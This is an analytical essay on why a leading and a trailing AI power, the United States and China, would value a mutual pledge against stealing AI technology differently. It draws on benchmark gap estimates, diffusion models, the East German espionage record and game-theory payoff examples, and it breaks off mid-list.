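# Why leading and trailing AI powers value a mutual no-theft pledge differently

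## What a no-theft pledge between AI powers would be, and who is ahead

A no-theft pledge between AI powers is a promise by two states not to steal each other's AI technology or help anyone else steal it. The obvious pair is the United States and China, whose companies build the world's most capable AI systems, but they have no such pledge. American officials accuse Chinese organisations of taking American AI technology on a large scale, and Beijing rejects the accusation. The two governments have spent much of 2026 talking about other AI risks.

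Both states would make the same promise, but the trailing state would give up more by keeping it, because the leader has more worth stealing. Any judgement about the pledge has to start with what there is to steal and how far apart the two states are.

### What there is to steal

The models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants consist of very long lists of numbers, called model weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers a little at a time until its answers improve. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Developers also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training and running models more cheaply or better.

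Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to another developer's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, without seeing the weights. Washington and Beijing disagree about whether that is theft. The weights of an open-weight model can't be stolen, because the developer publishes them for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that almost all of China's models are open-weight.

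Anyone with the computers to run a copied model can use it immediately, because the developer has already paid for the training. Open-weight models, which can be copied lawfully, illustrate this. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using cloud-based Nvidia chips and DeepSeek's recommended settings, CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test. A thief would have a somewhat harder time, since stolen weights may arrive without the right settings or the software that serves the model to users. The thief would also need the chips. CAISI used H200s and B200s. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under US licences, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi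 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A developer would lose control of a stolen model, just as it does when it releases an open one. The Biden administration observed in July 2024, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, that users can download open models, modify them and run them without the developer's knowledge or control.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The leader is the state whose AI developers are ahead at a given time, and the follower is the state that is behind. These labels can change over time and differ by field. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the United States first in number of models (50 to China's 30) and private investment, and China first in research publications and robots. The gap is how many months ago the leader had what the follower has now. The follower closes it partly through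 diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge by any route, from published papers to theft.

The research organisation Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one number. By that index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months in data that end in December 2025.

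The gap has varied a good deal around that average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at the end of March 2025, scored 144.6. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 on 25 July, about four months later. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 1 December, eight months after Google's release. Chinese scores had barely moved since July, while Google had reached 154 with Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are also rough. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of three points in one model's score shifts the gap by two and a half months, and Epoch AI's ranges are often that wide.

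Some of the disagreement between estimates is a matter of definition. Developers release models in jumps, a few weeks or several months apart, so there is seldom an American model with exactly the follower's score to count back to. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a personal blog, sets out the options: count from the nearest leading model above the follower's score, count from the nearest one below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare the lines. The choice matters. For 2026 Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. (That comparison is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States, though given China's preference for open models the two overlap.)

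CAISI fits trend lines to the capabilities of American and Chinese models, and the American line runs about eight months ahead. It estimates capability with a technique from psychological testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting each field equally. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored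 1260, so GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds.

DeepSeek's own figures showed a much closer race, with V4 roughly level with American models only two months old. Both results can be accurate for the tests used. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in all three public mathematics contests, by 97% to 92% in one of them. On ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 solved 46% and Opus 4.6 solved 63%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 44% and 60%. Tests on which every good model scores above 90% are no longer useful for comparing them, and developers may have trained on public questions, knowingly or not. CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two rivals, and outsiders cannot yet check PortBench. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which DeepSeek did not claim to have done.

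Much the same thing happened in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint government test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

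A small percentage gap between models' scores can correspond to a lag of many months. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 6% below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index but was eight months behind. Claims of near parity often rest on a percentage, such as the 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's index, reported by Caixin Global.

This evidence suggests that the United States leads by roughly four to eight months in general capability, and that China is level or ahead on particular tasks. DeepSeek V4 also cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven CAISI benchmarks. These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and withheld the model from the public. A thief would target models like that one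 first, and nobody outside the companies can say how large the gap is there.

### A promise in both directions

A no-theft pledge could be a single sentence, but a workable one would have to settle more. The two states would have to name what they protect, at a minimum model weights and algorithmic secrets. They would have to agree whose conduct counts, since a state can steal through its intelligence service, a company, or hackers it chooses not to stop. They would also need to rule out passing stolen material to third countries and have a way to raise suspected breaches. Because the two sides give up unequal things, the leader may have to offer the follower a concession in return for its signature.

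Unlike a mutual pledge, a national law against theft puts no obligation on the Chinese state, though it lets American prosecutors charge anyone within reach of American courts without another country's consent. A one-sided demand doesn't bind China either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation campaigns, and that Beijing called the charge groundless. In making such accusations, Washington tells Beijing to stop but takes on no duty of its own.

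A looser alternative to a pledge is "parallel" action, in which each government does what it thinks wise without making its conduct conditional on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends this approach, and MacCarthy and Schonander adopt it. Their model is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both leaders already wanted that, so the two sides only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement.

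A state that is behind in AI has little reason of its own to stop copying from the state ahead, which would get most of the benefit. A no-theft pledge therefore has to be an exchange in which each side's promise depends on the other's.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Officials disclosed the AI results separately. Bessent said that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent's remark is perhaps the closest officials have come to addressing theft in their public statements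 about the talks, but it concerns theft by outsiders, not by either government.

On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi visited Washington within days, and the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", along with a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident, and quotes Kratsios insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to the Chinese summary of the talks, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work jointly to prevent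 the misuse and abuse of AI. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that more sensitive matters such as distillation could come up at future meetings, once there was more trust.

On 10 November Bessent previewed the next round in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and he confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The account of the speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) does not mention theft.

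Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit of 18–19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA found that neither government had put this in a written statement, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 20 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

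Published summaries and press reports of the three summits show no announced commitment on AI theft by either government as of late November. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At least one analyst, Paul Triolo, wants theft on the agenda. He thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines on several subjects, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, answer that this is more than one can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They would allow red lines only after a long period of building confidence, and they reject any quid pro quo, such as American chips in return for Chinese limits on open models. Their advice is sensible for a forum in which technical experts compare testing methods, since a quarrel over espionage could easily end it. Events since July also fit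 their expectations better than Triolo's. The leaders have drawn only one red line, on military decisions, and it is a parallel commitment that each side could accept for its own reasons. But a dialogue that excludes trades is a poor place to negotiate a no-theft pledge, which only makes sense as a trade.

A trade must meet two conditions. The participation condition is that each side is better off with the agreement than without it, and the compliance condition is that each does better over time by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. The United States would probably meet the first easily, because it has less to copy and would be protecting a technological lead that Bessent describes as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's reason to sign is less clear, because it would be giving up one of its ways of catching up in return for a promise not to take technology that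 its companies mostly publish anyway.

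## What stolen AI technology is worth to each side

A trailing power that gives up theft loses the difference between what it could have by stealing and what it could have without stealing. If China could build a given American model itself in six months, stealing the model saves six months and the cost of the work. If China could not build it at all, the theft is worth much more. The leader's loss has to be calculated separately, because the leader still has the model after it is stolen.

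### What a thief gains

The simplest gain from theft is time. If the United States leads by four to eight months, stealing the best American model on the market gives China something it would otherwise have had four to eight months later. Banerjee, in an informal blog post titled *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that this is worth much while open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. He sees more value in models that a developer uses internally and has not released. If a lagging country stole a hypothetical GPT-8 that made AI research five times faster, it could in principle do six months of research in about five weeks and would have a far better chance of overtaking the leader.

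*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, also treats internal models as the most valuable thing to steal. It lists faster research, military uses such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, and a commercial use it calls "take and transfer". Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, and so get around American limits on chip sales.

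A thief also saves money on the training run and the failed experiments before it. Stolen weights save that money once, but algorithmic secrets can save it repeatedly. A method that halves the computing needed to train a model halves the follower's computing bill for every model it trains, until its own researchers find something as good. A state that plans to keep building models should therefore prefer the secrets. Weights are more useful to a state that wants a particular capability quickly, such as for cyber operations.

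The third gain is a capability that the follower could not build with what it has. The Soviet atomic bomb comes close to this. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spying on the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), the Western Allies had cornered the world's high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore made the simplest kind of bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for producing plutonium. Two spies separately handed over the American design for a plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. The stolen design thus weakened the Allies' control over materials. Similarly, a stolen method for training AI with fewer of the most advanced chips would weaken Washington's restrictions on China's access to them. The Soviet Union could still have built a bomb within a few years without spying, but the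 spies saved it time when even a small gain may have mattered a great deal.

### What a thief does not get

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Serving millions of users takes a large number of chips for as long as the service runs, and Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model. Selling access would also expose the thief, because a developer can train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. A careful thief would keep the model for its own laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services, which would need fewer chips to run it.

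Research also requires chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race between a leader and a follower, assuming that the pace of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. Under that assumption, a follower with the leader's best model and a quarter of its research computing power would advance at half the leader's speed.

Know-how is hard to steal. Spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, enough to convey the design of machinery and whole plants. The pages could not convey what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. People mostly learn that by working beside those who have it. A follower could try to bring over the people themselves, but Moscow never fully trusted the spies it brought home and made limited use of them. Weights contain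 even less of this knowledge than documents do. They reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, although Banerjee thinks anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well.

A theft also yields only the technology that exists at the time. Suppose that both countries' models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the recent pace of the frontier, and that the follower is six months behind. A stolen copy of the leader's best model starts out 7 points better than anything the follower has, but the follower's own models catch up in six months, and the copy is then useless. With a three-month gap, the copy starts 3.5 points ahead and stays useful for three months. The follower gets half the advantage for half as long, so halving the gap cuts the value of a single theft by three-quarters. This calculation leaves out any help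 the copy gives to the follower's own research, which would last longer.

The follower's lawful alternative to theft gets cheaper over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a simple framework in which each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated a frontier capability, others can usually copy it more cheaply as time passes, because chips get better, training methods need less computing and know-how circulates. More actors then find it worth acquiring. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost again, but they only delay the capability's spread. Sytsma would use the delay to build defences against the harms that the capability makes possible.

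The same reasoning limits what theft is worth. A follower should never value a stolen capability at more than the cost of reproducing it, plus the benefit of having it during the months that reproduction would take. Both amounts shrink after the first demonstration, and this can start within days. Five days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. The limit does little to protect the leader when the follower lacks an essential input, such as chips, because reproduction may then be unaffordable for years.

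Attackers who use a secret way into a developer's systems may lose it, because a developer that discovers a theft will tighten its security. Banerjee says attackers might therefore have only "one chance", though he would not be surprised if they had many. If they have only one, a follower with access to an American laboratory should hesitate to use it on a model that will be out of date in six months, and would do better to wait for something like the hypothetical GPT-8. A year without a known theft is therefore only weak evidence that the follower has no access, since it may be saving that access for later. By signing a pledge, the follower would give up the chance of a much larger theft later as well as the thefts it planned for this year.

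### How much of catching up comes from the leader

Gan's model includes an equation that separates what the follower works out for itself from what it gets from the leader. In words:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Capability runs from 0, for a system that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. The scenario starts with the leader at 0. The second term is diffusion, and δ is the fraction of the gap between the two sides that it closes each month. If the follower catches up or moves ahead, diffusion stops because there is nothing left to copy.

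In Gan's illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind, at −0.0585, and diffusion adds 10.6% of that gap (δ), or about 0.0062, a month. The follower's own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Now suppose that the leader stops. A follower six months behind might be expected to catch up in six months, but in this calibration it takes 12, because diffusion fades as the distance shrinks. Halfway there, diffusion adds half as much as it did at the start, and near the end it adds almost nothing. If own research stayed at a constant rate a, a starting distance G₀ would close in

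ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ months,

which comes to about 16 with the starting values above. The follower's growing computing power and improving models speed up its own research, to about 0.0032 a month by the end of the year, and that brings the time down to 12 months.

With δ set to zero and everything else unchanged, the same equation gives about 20 months. If the leader has stopped, everything the follower learns from it therefore saves the follower about eight months. Diffusion is worth more if the leader keeps going, because at the same capability the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so without diffusion it would fall further behind every month. Diffusion cannot put the follower ahead, though, since it ends when the two are level.

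Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the diffusion rate to them, so the 81% is not a measurement. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The 81% may be too high for China. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a follower at 13% of the leader's speed has less than 2% of the leader's research computing, unless it uses its chips far less efficiently. That seems very little for a country whose companies train models within months of the frontier. When Gan instead assumes that the follower does its own research at 42% of the leader's speed, diffusion supplies 41% of its initial progress, and it catches a halted leader in 7.6 months.

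Diffusion in this equation includes lawful spread as well as theft. A no-theft pledge would stop only the theft, and nobody has measured its share of the total. In Gan's results, halving all diffusion lengthens the time to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, and in the constant-speed version a 10% cut adds about 0.6 months. So if theft makes up a tenth of diffusion, a pledge that both sides kept perfectly would delay the follower by two or three weeks. If theft makes up half, the delay would be about three months.

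### What East Germany got from stealing

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates what East Germany gained from two decades of stealing Western technology. It studies the scientific and technical information that informants in the West passed to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The paper estimates that without this espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Total factor productivity is the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

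The study uses a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items of information received between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords written by Stasi evaluators. In an earlier working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of the items they could match concerned computers and electronics.

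They then compared each sector's inflow of stolen information, relative to its output, over three years with the change in its productivity gap over the next three. They controlled for patent applications (a stand-in for each side's own research), the size of the gap at the start, and fixed differences between sectors and between years. A sector with an inflow one standard deviation above the average narrowed its gap with West Germany by 6.9 percentage points more than it otherwise would have, according to the working paper.

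The Stasi may have sent more spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson isolated the part of the inflow that the Stasi was not steering at the time. One test used only information from informants already in place in 1970. Another used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen information also generally did not predict productivity in 18 other developed countries that never received it.

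Stasi evaluators gave the top mark to only 2.8% of the stolen items they graded, and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. The many items graded average had no detectable effect. Oddly, items with low marks also seem to have helped, which suggests that the grades were only a rough guide. The stolen material had a much stronger effect in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany. In the quarter of cases where it was furthest behind, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, presumably because East German engineers could not use what they received.

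In electronics, where the Stasi stole most, East Germany still lost ground. By the working paper's estimates, the West German sector was 4.8 times as productive as the East German one in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times as productive in 1989 without the espionage. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples for the 1-megabit memory chip in November 1986, but informants did not deliver the technology until 1988. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, says that espionage "hit a wall" when East Germany turned to advanced computing.

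Stealing also discouraged invention in East Germany, where sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Meyersson concludes that espionage is "a way to keep up", not a strategy for becoming a world leader. But it was cheap relative to its benefit, which Glitz and Meyersson put at about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. The former head of East German foreign intelligence told a parliamentary committee that its annual operating budget had been about 13.5 million West German marks and 17.5 million East German marks. Even if the budget figure is far too low, the return was very high.

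The finding about closeness is the most useful one for AI. East Germany gained most from theft where it was already near the frontier, while in Gan's model diffusion shrinks as the follower gets closer. These results are compatible, because the first concerns how much a follower can make of each stolen item and the second concerns how much is left to learn. Theft should be worth most to a follower that is good enough to use what it takes and still has a lot to take. Chinese companies are certainly good enough, and how much is left for them to take depends mainly on what American developers hold back.

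Other parts of the East German case apply less well to China. Western governments kept East Germany under a trade embargo, while China has far more lawful ways to learn. That may reduce the value of theft to China less than one would expect, because Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen information helped sectors with better access to imports about as much as it helped the rest. Speed is a bigger difference. An East German factory had to turn documents into products, and the study looks for results over three-year periods, whereas a copied model works as soon as the thief sets it up on suitable chips. Its benefits would come sooner and probably end sooner. Theft may also discourage research less in China, because East German firms were state-owned and could order technology from the Stasi, while China's AI companies compete with one another and have reasons to keep inventing.

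### What the leader loses, and what it could steal back

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German theft had no detectable effect on West German productivity or patenting, most likely because companies from the two countries hardly competed in the same markets. They note that the result could be different in an integrated market, where a thief can take the victim's customers. American and Chinese AI companies sell to some of the same customers, and The Cipher Brief's article warns that cheap models distilled from stolen ones could weaken the market position of American developers.

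Nobody knows how much money such losses amount to. The Cipher Brief's article cites an FBI estimate that Chinese theft of intellectual property and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. Glitz and Meyersson, also citing the FBI, put the cost of industrial espionage to the American economy at around $19 billion, and call this the lower end of a wide range. The two figures cover different things and come from different years, but estimates from the same agency that differ by a factor of thirty are a poor basis for negotiating. The leader also loses less than the full value of what the thief takes. If Sytsma is right that capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, the follower would soon have had many of them anyway, and the leader loses only the months in between.

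Those months matter most for security. An American lead in AI may give the United States better cyber defences or weapons for a time, and theft shortens that time. Theft also leaves the leader less time to be careful. In Gan's calibration, a leader can halt development for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If diffusion runs at half the rate, the leader can halt for 15.2 months and use the extra time for safety research. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that in one model of technology races, a project with a large lead can spend more on safety. Spying shrinks the lead and makes the rivals more hostile.

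The leader has much less to gain from stealing from the trailing side. Gan's equation assumes that technology diffuses only from the side that is ahead to the side that is behind, so the leader gains nothing. The German case fits this assumption fairly well. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of West German industrial espionage on any meaningful scale. Western services concentrated on political and military secrets, and East Germany had few industrial secrets that the West wanted.

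China has more technology worth stealing than East Germany had. Its AI companies publish most of their weights but keep some of their methods secret. An American company that spends billions of dollars on chips would pay a good deal to know every trick behind DeepSeek V4's low running costs. China's lead in robots may also rest on unpublished factory technology. The United States would gain from stealing these things, but only in particular fields, while China would gain from stealing American technology in almost every area of AI.

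## Why the same promise costs the two sides different amounts

China would give up more than the United States by promising not to steal. A numerical example shows how large a concession could make up the difference, and when the bargain would hold. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

One unit is the value of one month's progress in AI, which is worth the same to both sides. The follower is six months behind. Each year it steals enough to close 80% of the gap, so it gains 4.8 units and the leader loses the same amount. The leader also steals, but finds only 0.5 units' worth to take. Each side spends 0.4 units on guarding its own technology and 0.3 on stealing the other's. The leader's research reopens the six-month gap by the next year, so every year looks the same.

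| Each year, without a pledge | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from its own theft | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| Loss from the other side's theft | −0.5 | −4.8 |
| Spending on guarding | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Spending on stealing | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | +3.6 | −5.0 |

If both sides keep a pledge, neither steals or spends anything on guards or spies against the other. Both finish the year at 0, which leaves the leader 5.0 better off and the follower 3.6 worse off.

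### Only the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma

In any year each side can steal or refrain, so there are four possible outcomes. For simplicity, suppose both sides keep paying for guards in all four.

| | Follower refrains | Follower steals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader refrains | Leader −0.4, follower −0.4 | Leader −5.2, follower +4.1 |
| Leader steals | Leader −0.2, follower −0.9 | Leader −5.0, follower +3.6 |

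The leader is in the position of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. It gains 0.2 by stealing, whatever the follower does, but it ends at −5.0 when both steal and would end at −0.4 if neither did. The follower also gains by stealing whatever the leader does, but it prefers mutual theft to mutual restraint, earning 3.6 when both steal and losing 0.4 when neither does. Even if a pledge let it stop paying for guards, mutual restraint would only bring it to 0.

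The leader therefore can't deter the follower from stealing by threatening to steal in return, because the leader already steals and the follower loses only 0.5 a year to that theft.

In models of an AI race, both sides often face the same dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that finishes first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Any acceleration also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, to account for accidents, misuse or conflict.

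Accelerating alone thus raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers its payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution is stable as long as each expects the other to be cautious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so accelerating alone raises the expected prize by 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and each can expect 5, compared with 6 under mutual caution.

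The two countries in the RAND report are identical, so when both accelerate, their efforts cancel out and each has the same chance of winning as before but is worse off by c. Theft between a leader and a follower doesn't cancel out, because the leader has much more worth stealing. In the report, Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and a possible advantage for the country that comes second as features that would change the game.

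Abraham and colleagues find that two identical countries in a repeated game can keep each other cautious by threatening to accelerate forever after a breach. This can work if the new AI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and mutual caution brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. In the theft example, the follower's yearly return is 0 from mutual restraint and 3.6 from mutual theft, so the threat of a return to mutual theft would not deter it, however patient it was.

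In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar requirement for two competing AI firms, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A credible threat to return to racing can hold both firms to a safe pace only if each firm, not just the two combined, does better from pacing than from racing. In one of their equilibria (stable patterns of play), a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, and only the firm ahead ever slows down during that time.

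Some game-theory models allow the two sides to have different incentives. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers whether states would halt work on AI far more capable than humans. In its "Subversion" case, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The trailing state races on because it sees a small chance of overtaking and rates the danger lower. The paper is about halting development, not theft, but a trailing state's reasoning about a no-theft pledge is much the same.

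The follower would prefer mutual restraint, and would sign without compensation, if theft raised the risk of war or some other disaster enough to harm each side by more than 3.6 a year. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) report that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all their games. They also consider such thefts one of the most likely triggers of a major war late in an AI race. They base this judgement on role-playing, and there is little sign that Beijing shares it.

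### What the leader would have to pay

The leader can also change the follower's mind with a concession worth T units a year. The follower is better off signing if T is at least 3.6, and the leader is better off if T is at most 5.0, so any T in that range meets the participation condition for both sides.

The range is 1.4 wide, which is what the two sides together save by no longer guarding and stealing (0.7 each). If guarding and stealing cost nothing, theft would only move value from one side to the other. Without a pledge, the follower would gain 4.3 a year and the leader would lose 4.3. The follower would want at least 4.3 to sign and the leader would pay at most 4.3, so neither would gain from a pledge.

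The real saving may be small. East Germany's foreign intelligence service cost very little compared with the value of what it stole, so the follower might not save much by dismissing its spies. American developers would still have to guard against criminals and other states. If both sides kept all their guards after signing, the joint saving would fall from 1.4 to 0.6.

A more serious problem is that the leader still has whatever the follower copies, so it may lose less than the follower gains. If the leader lost only 3.4 when the follower gained 4.8, it would be 3.6 worse off each year without a pledge. The most it would concede would then be 3.6, which is also the least the follower would accept. If the leader lost less than 3.4, no concession could satisfy both sides. Glitz and Meyersson found no detectable effect of East German theft on West German productivity, and on that evidence alone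 a deal would be impossible. But American and Chinese companies compete for some of the same customers, and the two governments compete militarily. If Washington values its lead for security reasons, it may lose more than China gains, which would leave more room for a deal than in the example.

The example also sets the leader's loss from the concession equal to the follower's gain. Some concessions could benefit China more than they hurt the United States, which would widen the range.

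### When both sides would keep their word

Having signed, either side could still cheat. The follower could accept the concession and go on stealing, and the leader could stop delivering it.

Suppose the leader delivers the concession every year. If the follower steals, the leader detects it at the end of that year with probability p. Detection ends the deal for good, and both sides go back to stealing. Both sides value a unit next year at 0.9 units today, a unit the year after at 0.81, and so on, so one unit every year forever is worth 10 units today.

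An honest follower's future is worth 10T. A follower that steals for one year collects T and gains another 4.5, the 4.8 it steals less the 0.3 it spends on stealing. If the leader catches it, the follower gets 3.6 a year from then on, which is worth 36. If not, the deal continues. The follower keeps its word if

10T ≥ T + 4.5 + 0.9 × [36p + 10T(1 − p)]

which simplifies to

9p(T − 3.6) ≥ 4.5, or T ≥ 3.6 + 0.5/p.

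The left side of 9p(T − 3.6) ≥ 4.5 is what the follower risks: the deal's yearly advantage over mutual theft, multiplied by 9 for all future years and by the chance of being caught. The right side is the gain from one year's cheating. (The 0.5 in the last formula is 4.5 divided by 9, and has nothing to do with the 0.5 that the leader steals.)

The leader's sum is easier, because the follower notices at once when the concession stops. A leader that stops paying might as well steal in the same year, for a net gain of 0.2. From the next year it loses 5.0 a year, which is worth −45 today. Paying forever costs it 10T, so it keeps paying if

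−10T ≥ 0.2 − 45, or T ≤ 4.48.

With a detection probability of 0.75, the follower needs at least 4.27 and the leader will give up to 4.48, so a deal is possible. With a probability of 0.5, the follower needs 4.6 and no deal can last. A lasting deal requires a probability of at least about 0.57, which means that four in seven breaches are discovered and traced within the year.

Gan finds that a much lower chance of detection, about 32%, is enough to hold a follower to a pause in AI development. His payoffs are also invented, and he gives both sides a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is worth 2.5 to each, an undetected breach 3.2 and a race 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is detected, so a chance of detection of about one in three is enough to deter it. The follower in the theft example gains 4.5 from a year's cheating and risks less than 1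 unit a year, so deterring it takes a higher chance of detection or a very long future. If both sides valued next year at 0.8 of this one instead of 0.9, the deal would fail even if detection were certain.

Several other things could close the narrow range between 4.27 and 4.48:

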